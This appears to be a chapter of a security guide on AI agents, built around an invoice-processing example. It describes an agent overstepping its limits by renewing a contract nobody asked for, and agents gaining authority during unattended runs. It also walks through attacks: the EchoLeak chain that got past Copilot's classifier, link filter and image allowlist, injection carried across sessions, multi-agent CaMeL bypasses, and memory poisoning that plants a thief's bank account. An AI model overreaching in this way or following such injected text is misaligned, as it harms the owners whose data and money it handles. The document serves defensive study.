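Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot instruct the model, and without external communication the agent cannot send the data out.

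A single tool can give an agent access to private data, expose it to untrusted input and let it send data out. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish what it found in a proposed change. Vendors usually respond to such reports by blocking the route by which data leaves. That doesn't help people who combine tools from different suppliers, since any tool that can load an image or offer a link may provide another route. Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

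Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. An agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check has to validate them.

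Meta's rule mainly adds the change of state in C to the trifecta. Suppose the invoice agent could read email and edit the firm's records but had no way to send anything out. The trifecta would be incomplete, and the agent couldn't leak the order list, but an attacker could still make it replace a supplier's account number or delete an order. Under Meta's rule, this agent has all three properties and needs supervision. The drawback of the wider rule is that it covers far more agents, because most useful work changes something.

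### Three versions of the invoice agent

An agent with **B and C but no untrusted input** has the firm's records and can act on them, but reads nothing that outsiders wrote. This is the laptop version, in which the owner types in every amount. For a similar email assistant, Meta suggests processing only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. That reduces the number of possible attackers but doesn't remove property A, because email from a known sender is still untrusted input. Meta's stricter example is an internal coding agent that filters every data source by author.

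**A and C, without sensitive access.** The agent reads invoices and replies to suppliers, but it has no order list, bank details or saved logins. It could acknowledge an invoice or ask for a missing reference number, but it couldn't check an amount. The firm's inbox is itself private data, so the owner would need a separate address for invoices and a new session for each message, so that one supplier's text is never in the same context as another's prices.

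**A and B, without outward effects.** The agent reads the email, compares it with the orders and prepares drafts, but it can't send messages or edit records. The owner releases the payments in the morning. This version keeps more of the useful work than the other two. The attacker's one opening is to get a false account number into a draft and hope that the owner approves it. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious results of injection, but here the response is a payment draft, which moves money once somebody approves it. The code that compares account numbers with a stored list therefore still matters.

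### Limits of the rule

In the second version, the agent has no access to private data, but combining untrusted input with the ability to change state is still unsafe in general. A hijacked agent with only those two properties could send fraudulent requests to the firm's customers from the firm's own address. Meta expects no meaningful impact in this configuration, but its example is an agent in a test environment. An account that sends email in the firm's name is arguably a "sensitive system", in which case the agent also has property B and no longer fits the configuration Meta treats as safe. The protection therefore depends on how the operator interprets "sensitive", which the rule leaves open.

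Splitting the work across sessions can satisfy the rule without making the agent safer. Suppose one session reads the night's email and writes a summary, and another session, which can see the bank details and send messages, reads the summary. No session has all three properties on paper, but the attacker's text can travel inside the summary. The split works if only narrow, checked values cross over, such as an amount and an invoice number, because they have no room for an instruction. (Stored notes that a later session reads back raise the same problem.)

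Meta also allows an agent to change configuration within a session. For example, it might research something on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the web pages remain in the context, and restoring communication later would give the agent all three properties at once (untrusted input, access to internal systems and the ability to communicate).

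Some work needs all three and can't wait for a person. If the invoice agent has to answer suppliers overnight using the firm's records, nobody is awake to approve the replies. Meta concedes that such background processes are hard to fit into the rule. It hopes other models might eventually supervise them, but that would bring back the kind of probabilistic check that adaptive attackers beat in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that asking people for approval leads to fatigue and exposes the approver to social engineering.

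Meta itself says that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. It also says the rule supplements least privilege (giving each component only the access it needs) and doesn't replace it. The rule works best as a quick way to find agents that need a closer look. An agent that passes may still be able to do a lot of damage, because the rule limits how many kinds of access it has, not how much of each.

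### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data when the recipient later asked it an ordinary question. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the attack got past several protections:

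1. A classifier was supposed to detect injected instructions, but the email read like a normal business request and passed.
2. Copilot's retrieval step placed the outsider's text in the same context as confidential documents.
3. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers but missed one of the formats in which a link can appear.
4. The chat window loaded images automatically from approved sites only. One approved Microsoft service, however, would fetch any address it was given, including the attacker's.

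The boundary between outside email and internal documents failed at the second step, so the later controls could only try to contain the result. Two of those controls were ordinary code that failed because it didn't cover every case. The approved service was a confused deputy because it used its trusted status to carry out a request the attacker had written.

In EchoLeak, data left through Copilot's chat window. A designer applying the Rule of Two might have missed this route and concluded from Copilot's list of tools that it lacked property C, because it couldn't send email by itself. An assessment of outward communication therefore has to include whatever other software does with the agent's output.

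Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. EchoLeak is probably less novel than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they call it the first known case of an injection weaponised to take data from a production system. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products.

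### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, decides what the agent will do before any untrusted text can influence the decision. It extends a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two models with different privileges. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its components. For the invoice agent they would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads the owner's request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the new invoices, extracts the number and amount from each, finds the matching order and drafts a payment.
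2. An interpreter runs the program. It calls the tools and keeps their results in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs to make sense of an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function uses these records to allow or deny the call.

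The first three steps provide control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines this as confining execution to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. An email can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. If the plan contains no step that forwards the order list, no wording in an invoice can add one.

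An attacker can still corrupt the values. A deceptive invoice might lead the quarantined model to return £9,400 instead of £940, and the program would then use the wrong number. The policies in the fourth step are meant to catch this, and somebody has to write them for every tool.

CaMeL assumes that the owner's request is trustworthy, but Tallam and Miller (2025) object in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker may persuade a user to paste a harmful request. It also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, though these usually come from outside developers. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL needs tools with meaningful actions, such as "draft a payment". It is hard to write a useful policy for a browser agent that only clicks and types.

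Side channels, unintended signals that reveal data, are another gap. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times. Each request is harmless, but whoever keeps the server's log can count them and learn the number. They also note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer, so a summary can pass an attacker's instruction on to the person reading it.

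The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no data policies configured. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The first two agents treated the instruction only as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which read that request as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

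This is another case of the split-session problem. In a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. Even the lower rate breaks the guarantee, which was supposed to hold for every attack. A repair that sends trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels reduced the rate to 0.0%.

### FIDES: labels on data

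FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. To keep untrusted data from influencing important choices, it attaches two labels to everything the agent handles. One label shows whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it.

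Suppose the owner and a supplier may both read the supplier's email, while only the owner may read the order list. Text based on both gets this label:

(U, {owner, supplier}) ⊔ (T, {owner}) = (U, {owner})

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining the labels. If the agent tries to send that text to the supplier, a confidentiality policy blocks the message because the supplier isn't among the permitted readers. A second policy allows consequential actions only when trusted data alone determined them.

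Reading an email would normally make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format, such as yes or no to whether the email contains an invoice. An attacker may be able to falsify that answer but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the planner see and act on it.

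The formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of actions, changing only the secret data does not change the data an outsider can observe. The choice of sequence can still reveal something about the secret. If the agent emails a supplier only when the firm's bank balance is low, the supplier can infer from the email that the balance is low. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would forbid nearly every outward action after the agent had read a secret. Their model also does not cover timing.

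The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator has no list of attacks to consult and must work out which fields an outsider could have written. Wrongly labeling a field "trusted" would let an attack through without breaking any policy.

### Policy checks on each action

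A simpler approach, as in Progent and *SecureClaw* (2026), leaves the agent loop as it is and checks each tool call against rules just before it runs. This stops harmful calls whatever the model requests, but only if every route to the action passes through the check and somebody has anticipated the harmful call. A rule that allows email to suppliers, for example, by itself allows damaging replies as well as useful ones.

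Such rules are hard to write because the right permissions change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one GitLab issue, which needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. For browser agents, they describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages sent to the website because these show the purpose of an action better than clicks do.

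CaMeL checks calls one at a time as well, so it may discover a forbidden step only after completing many others. CaMeLoT examines the whole plan before any tool runs. One of its policies concerns payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point of every possible run". The policy allows the agent to send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source. If the firm applied the same condition to drafts, it would stop the theft but also block every draft that copied its amount from an invoice. The firm could instead use the invoice only to find the order and take the amount from its own order list. Invoices with an unexpected delivery charge would have to wait for the owner. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, for example that an open ticket is closed, which CaMeL's own policies can't express.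 CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it treats loops in a simplified way.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most evaluations of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications, plus planted attacks. *Kairos* (2026) used two of its agent models to compare Progent with CaMeL, whose policies were switched on. The two FIDES rows below are for GPT-4o, and their task figures are unweighted averages of Costa and colleagues' results for the four applications.

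| Evaluation | Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos*, first model | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38% |
| *Kairos*, first model | Progent | 11.5% | 78% |
| *Kairos*, second model | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40% |
| *Kairos*, second model | Progent | 5.4% | 82% |
| Costa and colleagues | No protection | 152 attacks | 84% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES with policies | 0 attacks | 50% |

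The attack counts for FIDES exclude cases that Costa and colleagues, on inspection, judged harmless or wrongly scored. They report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent bound by the same policies, which completes only about 42%. FIDES completes roughly two-fifths fewer tasks than an agent with no protection.

*SecureClaw* found a similar trade-off when it ran an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces the original CaMeL results, in which CaMeL completed between 62% and 81% of tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, depending on the application. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half in three applications and 1.4% in travel. A single completion rate for CaMeL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing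 the model and the policy settings.

The policies seem to cause most of the lasting loss in task completion. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with policy checks completed 18 of 48 tasks, while a comparable agent with more flexible rules completed roughly twice as many. Better models handle the separation of plan and data more easily. With OpenAI's o1 and no policy checks, FIDES was only 6.3% behind an ordinary agent. But a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids. Many of the blocked banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is close to what a firm wants an invoice agent to do.

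AgentDojo may also overstate how well these defences work. *Kairos* and *SecureClaw* used its ready-made attacks, so Progent's attack success rates could rise against an attacker who adapts to the defence. *AgentDyn* (2026), which has more tasks that change as the agent works, found that five defences lost much more usefulness there than on AgentDojo. Token use also varies between defences. For agents that operate a computer screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured 1.88 times the usual number of tokens with a CaMeL design and 29.6 times with a FIDES design, which resends the full history to the planner at every step.

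### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The owner can also limit the damage a hijacked agent can do by giving it less access. A task-scoped credential grants only the access that one task needs and then expires. To process the night's invoices, the agent might get one credential for reading a single mail folder and another for creating payment drafts without releasing them, both valid until 6 a.m. Such a credential is close to Hardy's capability, since it both identifies a resource and grants limited use of it.

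The mail server and the bank enforce these limits themselves, so they refuse other requests even if the attacker has taken over the harness along with the model. A check inside the harness couldn't guarantee that. This works only if the services offer such narrow permissions and the agent can't issue itself new ones. A narrow credential protects very little if the agent runs under the owner's account and can read her saved logins.

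Long tasks make it harder to set the scope of an agent's permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who first asks for a comment on an issue and then for a summary of it. Starting again with an empty context is secure but loses the earlier work. If the agent keeps its context while its permissions grow, untrusted text may influence which permissions it gets. AgentDojo's applications are simulated, so its results can't show how many real tasks would fail because a credential was too narrow.

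A credential's expiry and scope protect against different things. If the agent's mail credential expires at 6 a.m., a thief who copies it can't use it after that. But if an email hijacks the agent at midnight, only the credential's narrow scope limits the damage for the next six hours.

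## Long runs without a person watching

The owner's next change is to let the invoice agent work overnight. People describe an agent like this as autonomous for long periods, which can mean four different things:

- a lot of time passes between the start and the end of a run;
- the agent takes many steps, a step being one request to the model plus the tool calls that follow;
- nobody is there to answer a question or refuse an action;
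- the agent has standing permission to start work, for example whenever an email arrives.

An agent waiting for a supplier's answer can run for a week but take only five steps. Comparing two runs helps show which of the four matters for which threat. In the first, an email arrives at 3 a.m. and starts the agent, which works for ten minutes while its owner sleeps. In the second, the owner and the agent spend a week clearing a year's backlog of invoices, and she approves every message and change beforehand.

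| Threat | Ten minutes, unwatched | One week, watched | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent emails the order list to a stranger | Ten minutes is plenty, and nobody can refuse | The owner can refuse | Absence of a person |
| At least one email contains an attack that works | The agent reads a few emails | It reads thousands | Number of steps |
| A thief uses a copied credential | The credential can expire within minutes | It must last all week or renew itself | Elapsed time |
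| The agent loses an early instruction | Unlikely in a short conversation | Likely, as the harness summarises old text | Number of steps |
| An outsider decides when the agent runs | Any email starts it | Only the owner starts it | Standing permission |

Any single attack is worse in the short run, but the long run is exposed to more attacks. Standing permission to repeat the short run can reverse that difference in exposure, because ten minutes of work after every incoming email soon adds up to more reading than the week with the backlog.

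### Who counts as watching

Joshi defines a turn as everything between a message that starts work and the moment the harness gives control back. Under his rule, a turn counts as watched only if a message that started it is marked as sent by the person. Messages from schedules, bots and other agents have no such mark. In an unwatched turn, the harness immediately refuses every action it would normally ask about and tells the model that nobody is there. Otherwise the request would wait forever.

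The harness has to decide for each turn whether a person is watching. If it marked the whole conversation as watched, a job that starts at midnight would run with the owner's authority because she sent a message at noon. Joshi lists other ways an unattended run can gain authority it shouldn't have: a reminder inherits the owner's authority hours later, a scheduled job runs a settings command that adds a permission, or an agent schedules another run with looser rules than its own. He labels the rule as reasoned rather than fully tested, although his own harness passed the matching item on his checklist.

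The mark proves only that the owner started the turn. If she types "process this week's invoices" at 5 p.m. and goes home, the turn still counts as watched. Any request for approval then waits for her, usually without a time limit, so the work stalls but does no harm. Actions that need no approval continue with nobody there to interrupt them.

If an agent refuses everything that needs a person, its owner must decide in advance what it may do alone. Giving scheduled jobs the most permissive setting avoids this preparation, but Joshi points out that a scheduled task that reads a poisoned page can then act on it with full access to the command line and the network.

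### Task length and running time

The best-known measure of how much work agents can do alone is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on each task, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

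A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this is not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many small tasks also don't add up to a long one. If a person needs two minutes per invoice, 300 invoices take ten hours, but METR counts them as a two-minute task done 300 times. A model with a short time horizon can therefore work all night and read 300 documents from strangers.

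The 2025 paper estimated that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on new tasks, and most results stayed within the earlier margins of error. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds continued exponential growth in some capabilities, but weaker results where the work needs judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged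 none of them useful.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can require different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

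Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in messy settings. His argument about the current level of ability is strong, though OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement. The failure rate also matters to anyone deciding whether to leave an agent alone, and in October agents still failed on about two in three of the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

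Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, the JavaScript runtime he created, in 11 days. That figure is calendar time, so it can't be compared with a time horizon, and it doesn't show how much of that time a person was watching.

### The chance of at least one compromise

Call it an exposure each time the agent reads something an attacker could have written, and let *p* be the chance that one exposure compromises the agent. If exposures are independent, so that the outcome of one reveals nothing about the next, the formula for repeated attempts applies here too. The agent gets through *n* exposures safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one compromise is what remains:

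P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each message has a 0.1% chance of compromising an agent, the chance of at least one compromise in 1,000 messages is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. An agent that reads 100 messages a night would pass 50% on the seventh night. To keep the risk under 5% for a year at that pace, the chance per message would have to be below roughly one in 700,000.

The probability *p* depends on both the share of messages that are attacks and how often an attack works. Opus 5's published failure rate was 0.2% for a single attempt, so half of all messages would have to be attacks to give *p* = 0.1%. Attackers had an 8.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gray Swan's later contest, and at that rate one attack in every 85 messages would be enough. A *p* of 0.1% is probably too high for an ordinary inbox and a well-defended model, but it could be too low for a firm that attackers are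 targeting.

### When exposures are not independent

A more general formula needs no independence:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance that exposure *i* compromises the agent, given that no earlier exposure did. Correlated failures lower these values, and adaptive attackers raise them.

Failures are correlated when they share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a weakness that lets each message succeed 1% of the time, and a 90% chance that it has no weakness at all. The average is still 0.1% per message. After 1,000 messages, however, the chance of at least one compromise is about 10%, not 63%, because each message that fails makes it more likely that the weakness isn't there. For a given average, uncertainty of this kind can never raise the result above the simple formula's. (The function (1 − *p*)^*n* is convex in *p*, so averaging it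 over possible values of *p* gives at least as high a chance of escape as using the average *p*.)

The lower figure is less reassuring than it looks because the expected number of successful attacks is one in either case, so an agent with the weakness can expect about ten. Everyone else using the same model has the weakness too, and one attacker can reach them all.

Ordinary failures cluster in a similar way. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

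*p*ᵢ rises if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. If an attacker's success rate starts at 0.1% per message and doubles after every 100 messages, the chance of at least one compromise within 500 messages is about 96%, compared with 39% at a constant rate. The doubling is a made-up example, but tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence that stops nearly all attacks can stop very few once attackers adapt. An agent that answers email overnight gives the attacker replies to learn from, and nobody is there to notice hundreds of strange messages from the same address. A cap on messages per sender would slow the attacker down, though an attacker can use many addresses.

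### Credentials and permissions that outlast their purpose

A long run needs either a long-lived credential or one that renews itself. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived, task-scoped credentials. But if the agent can get a new ten-minute credential whenever the old one expires, an attacker who controls the agent has access for as long as it keeps running. Renewal therefore has to depend on something outside the agent, such as a separate program that stops renewing the credential when the job should be over.

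According to OpenAI, suspending an agent's access should block new credentials, end the tasks and sessions already under way, and notify the services that accept the old credentials. Operators should then check that the suspension worked. On an overnight run, these steps wait until morning unless another program triggers them.

Permissions can also last too long. Suppose the owner clicks "always allow" so that the agent can write to one supplier about a disputed delivery. The permission remains after the dispute ends, and its scope depends on how the harness stored it. Joshi distinguishes permission for one exact command, for every command that begins the same way, and for a whole tool. With permission for the whole tool, an attacker could use it weeks later to email anybody. Joshi also lists a fault in which an old "always allow" overrides a newer prohibition, so the owner may not be able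 to block an action by forbidding it later.

### Instructions lost in a summary

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Before a conversation reaches the limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. One harness that Joshi examined does this at 50% of the limit and another at 85%.

A summary paraphrases, so it can easily lose exceptions. At 6 p.m. the owner might tell the agent not to answer one supplier until a credit note arrives. By midnight the summary may include only her request for help with supplier email. The agent would then answer that supplier, even though no attacker had interfered. A summary can also keep a stranger's request but drop the label showing that a stranger wrote it. If the agent saves that summary in its memory, the mistake carries over to later sessions.

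Joshi requires three things to survive any number of summaries: the standing rules, copied again from their source; the person's typed messages, word for word up to a size limit; and facts that the harness measured itself, such as which files changed. He tested this with a deliberately lossy summariser, applied three times in a row. But a decision the owner makes by clicking an option can still be lost, because it is stored as a tool result, not as a typed message. A single huge paste can also use up the whole size limit. For an important rule, a check in code is safer because it doesn't depend on what remains in the model's context.

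### Errors that build on each other

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) includes long-horizon instability and irreversible chains of tool calls among the risks of autonomy. It classifies these risks but doesn't measure how often they occur. Long runs worry people because small error rates add up over many steps. If each step were right 99% of the time and mistakes were never corrected, all 100 steps of a run would be right only 37% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic because agents do correct some of their mistakes, and it leaves out how much damage one mistake does.

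The harm from a mistake in an unattended run depends largely on how much later work relies on it before somebody notices. If an invoice agent matches a supplier to the wrong record at 11 p.m., every later draft for that supplier is wrong too. A person who checked the first draft would have had only one to fix.

The harness can start such a chain itself. In one of Joshi's tests, the harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command was still running and later finished. An agent that relied on the report could reasonably run the command again, which would leave the firm with two drafts for one invoice. After a crash, by contrast, his harness marks an interrupted call as "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

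### Overreach without an attacker

In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Invoice processing would stop without it, so the agent tries to renew the subscription. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, renewing means signing a new contract with legal consequences, which nobody asked the agent to do.

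In a hypothetical case, an agent running unattended renews a subscription because it infers that renewing would help with its task and it already has each permission it needs. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask first, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. Some owners would be delighted with the renewal, but the agent has no authority to make that choice for them.

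Defences against injection don't necessarily help here. If the renewal date and the price come from the firm's own records, there is no untrusted text to label or detect. An approved-vendor list doesn't help either, since the vendor is on it. The operator has to limit the kinds of commitment the agent may make, for instance with a payment tool that accepts only payments matched to an existing order.

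OpenAI suggests asking what an agent's "maximum completed effect" is, meaning the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is needed. For the laptop version of the invoice agent, that is a wrong draft, but for the overnight version with a company card for small purchases, it is a signed contract. This question is easier to answer than how likely the agent is to go wrong, and it applies equally whether the cause is an attacker, a misunderstanding or excessive initiative.

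### What approval prompts can do

Requiring a person to approve important actions can't work during an unwatched run, where the harness must either wait for someone to return or refuse the action. Approval also works less well than hoped when somebody is present.

One reason agents run without a person watching is the number of approval requests. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, measured approval prompts on 45% to 57% of tool calls in a set of coding tasks, or 13 to 18 interruptions in a 30-step job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, with some reports in both groups. People mostly write reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers can't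 show how often approval fails overall, but they do show that some users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off.

People can have good reasons to turn off approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each step to watching the overall direction, which could well be a better use of their attention. When the agent runs overnight, though, its actions are still approved automatically but nobody is there to interrupt it.

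The other reason is that a prompt may not give a person enough information to judge the request. They need to know what the action will do and whether it fits the task, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on phone permissions that showing a prompt ensures neither. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common prompt in real products, a raw command on a single line, is also among the least informative. Some products show a comparison of old and new text for file edits, or describe a whole plan in plain language, but they don't do this for the individual commands that make up most requests.

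The model may write part of the approval prompt, so a hijacked agent can put a reassuring explanation next to a dangerous command. Joshi therefore has the harness show its own warning first. He also advises against approving flagged actions from a phone notification, which has too little room to show what they cover.

Reducing the number of approval prompts helps only if the system still asks about the actions an attacker would exploit. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who become more likely to say yes with every prompt in a ten-task session. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded 31% of the time, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The approvers' fatigue is an assumption, and changing it changes the ranking of policies. On ordinary tasks, the designs that tied each approval to a specific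 effect needed 0.75 prompts per task on average. At that rate, an agent processing 100 invoices overnight would leave its owner about 75 requests.

### Limits that hold while nobody is there

Some limits need no decision at the moment of action. The simplest is a spending limit, provided it covers the total. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when only single payments were limited, and never when the sum over a period was limited too. The owner should also cap the agent's own running costs, since an agent stuck in a loop can make many paid model requests overnight. Joshi notes that a harness that checks its budget only after each reply can exceed it while tools are running.

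Zhao's system offers leases, approvals that expire after a set time, so a forgotten one eventually stops working. A lease for the supplier dispute might run until Friday, and the owner can renew it if the dispute lasts longer. The expiry date doesn't limit what the agent can do with the approval before Friday.

A third approach is to let the agent take reversible actions freely and stop it before irreversible ones. Zhao's system gives each coding agent a private copy of the project, where it can edit files and run tests without asking. The agent needs approval or a lease only to merge its changes into the real project. In logs of 52 real coding sessions, prompting for every change would have interrupted 53% of tool calls, and Zhao's system would have reduced that to about 1%. In a test with 80 attacks, all of them succeeded on an unprotected machine and none succeeded against the system.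 However, Zhao built the system and ran the tests, and a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts. The protection also works only if the agent has no other way to reach the real files.

A private copy works for files because the owner can discard it. The owner can't take back a sent email or the information in it, and OpenAI points out that approving the final message doesn't undo earlier access to sensitive data. The overnight invoice agent would therefore have to save its replies, like its payments, as drafts, and suppliers would wait until morning for an answer.

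Leaving eighty drafts for the morning with one "approve all" button could get the owner into the habit of approving without reading, just as eighty separate prompts could. Ordinary code can first batch the drafts whose amount matches an order and whose account number matches the stored one. The owner can then check the few that don't match one by one, while she is awake and can call the supplier.

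## Memory and other stored state

The owner's morning check compares the account number in each draft with a stored one, which protects her only if an attacker can't change the stored number. If the agent keeps the supplier records itself, one convincing email might lead it to replace the stored number with a thief's, and drafts of payments to the thief would then pass the check.

Stored state is anything that outlasts a session and can influence a later one. For the invoice agent it includes:

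- saved memories, notes about suppliers and summaries of earlier conversations;
- a retrieval database, which holds documents and returns those that best match a question;
- configuration files with its permissions and standing instructions;
- installed skills, which are files of instructions for one kind of task;
- scheduled tasks.

A poisoned skill or settings file can do more harm than a false fact in memory. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file. An injected prompt could make Amp add commands to the list it runs without approval. A poisoned scheduled task starts without a later request from the owner.

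Memory poisoning means planting content in stored state so that it influences later sessions. An ordinary injection lasts only as long as the session's context. It can still do permanent damage, for example by sending out the order list, but to repeat the attack, the attacker has to get the text in front of the agent again. After memory poisoning, the harness reloads the attacker's text automatically. Memory poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, in which the attacker plants documents that a developer later trains on. Training on them alters the model's weights and can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas memory poisoning leaves the weights unchanged and affects only agents that read the store.

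A malicious email that stays in the inbox is a borderline case of stored state. The agent may find it again months later, but the email still has a sender and a date. If the agent copies a claim from the email into a note, the note may omit both.

### From an email to the agent's own knowledge

Suppose the firm buys paper from a supplier called Harlow, and a thief wants the next payment.

1. On Monday night the agent reads an email in Harlow's name. It claims that Harlow has changed banks and that the firm's accounts office has approved the new details.
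2. The agent has a standing instruction to remember useful facts about suppliers, so it saves a note: "Harlow: approved bank details, account ending 4471."
3. The note leaves out where the claim came from. "Approved" was the thief's word, but it now looks like part of the firm's own records.
4. On Thursday the owner types in an order from Harlow and asks for a payment draft. The agent loads its notes and fills in the thief's account number.

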